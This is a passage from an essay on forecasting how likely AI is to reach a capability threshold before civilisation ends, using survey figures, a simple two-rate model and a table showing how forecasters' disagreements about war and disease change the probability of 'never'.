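The tournament's follow-up survey supports this. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI existed by 2070. AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world just as much, so any such AI would very likely be above the threshold. If a superforecaster with the median estimates gave AGI by 2070 a hypothetical 20% chance, futures with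 AGI by then would account for 0.2 of her 0.225 percentage points of extinction risk. That would leave very little risk from AI that never got that far.

Weaker AI could still help end civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe, and two of them don't require AI that has reached the threshold. AI could make wars more destructive or more likely to escalate, and it could speed up dangerous research in fields such as biology faster than governments can respond. For example, a program that designs proteins might help someone make a deadly virus even if it couldn't do other intellectual work, such as drafting contracts.

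Nuclear weapons are a particular concern because an error could cause a war within minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes growing opportunities to build AI into nuclear command and control systems, and falling barriers to doing so. If an AI warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack, a country might fire its missiles before anyone noticed the mistake.

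AI might also reduce these dangers, as some teams in the tournament argued. It could help to detect a new disease early, design a vaccine, or find weaknesses in a power grid before an enemy does. It is unclear whether AI will do more to improve security or to weaken it before it reaches the threshold.

If the harmful effects dominate, building AI faster no longer removes the risk. Suppose that *c* has two parts, a background rate of 0.01% and an extra danger equal to 1% of *a*, because faster progress brings more dangerous tools each year:

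c = 0.01% + 0.01 × a.

With *a* at 2%, *c* is 0.03%, and the chance that civilisation ends first is 1.5%. With *a* at 20%, *c* is 0.21% and the chance is 1.0%. Without the extra danger, the same increase in *a* would have cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.05%. However fast AI develops, the risk in this example never falls below about 1%, because that much of it comes from approaching the threshold rather than from waiting.

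The Uncertain Future left out this connection. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the model treats a user's uncertainties as independent, which is one of its main simplifications. They aren't independent, because, for example, a general rate of progress could make every technology arrive earlier or later than expected. The model also let smarter scientists speed up AI research without speeding up the invention of new dangers, though a tool that makes researchers better at AI research will often make them better at inventing dangerous technologies too.

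A war can lower *a* by destroying chip factories and scattering researchers, and raise *c* by leaving countries poor and hostile. Assuming that the two rates are independent therefore understates how bad a run of bad luck would be.

### How likely is it that the end comes first?

As a rough estimate, suppose there is an 80% chance that *a* is about 5%, which gives AI an even chance of reaching the threshold within 14 years, and a 20% chance that progress stalls and *a* is only 0.5%. These figures assume that no lasting barrier exists and that people don't give up AI for good, since other parts of the calculation cover those cases.

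With *c* at 0.02%, the probability that civilisation ends first is 0.4% if progress is fast and 3.8% if it is slow. The weighted average is 1.1%. Most of that comes from the slow case, even though it is only a quarter as likely as the fast one.

Using Ord's rate excluding AI risk would raise the estimate to about 4%, and using a rate of 0.003% would lower it to about 0.2%. AI below the threshold might add about half a percentage point if it makes war and disease more dangerous, but it could also make the world safer. About 1% therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that civilisation ends for good before AI reaches the threshold, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 5%.

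### Why people who agree about AI can disagree about "never"

An illustration with round figures shows how the chance of a permanent end combines with the other two routes. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a lasting barrier and, if there is none, a 2% chance that people give up AI for good. Let *a* be 2% and *c* be 0.1%. The chance that AI reaches the threshold before a permanent end is then 2/2.1, or 95.2%, so

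P(never) = 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.952 ≈ 9.5%.

If we assume that civilisation survives, as some of the expert surveys did, the last factor drops out and the probability of "never" is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.9%.

The next table keeps the barrier at 3% and renunciation at 2%, and changes only the two yearly rates.

| | c = 0.1% | c = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| a = 0.2% | 37% | 9.5% |

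Two forecasters who both put *a* at 0.2% can agree about how hard AI is to build, how long it will take and whether people will keep trying, yet one gives "never" a 37% chance and the other 9.5% because they disagree only about war, disease and recovery. More evidence about language models won't resolve the disagreement unless it persuades them both that AI will reach the threshold soon. Their estimates would be much closer together at a higher *a*.

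Forecasters with very different beliefs can also reach the same answer, as in the two cells that contain 9.5%. One forecaster expects AI fairly soon in a dangerous world, while the other expects it to take centuries in a much safer one. Their answers match because the ratio between the rate at which AI arrives and the rate at which civilisation ends is the same for both.

Rayhawk and colleagues split their forecast into parts partly so that people could find disagreements like these. For "never", the most useful estimate to compare is its probability if civilisation were certain to survive. If two people agree on that but still disagree about the overall probability of "never", comparing their estimates of nuclear war would be more useful than arguing about AI.
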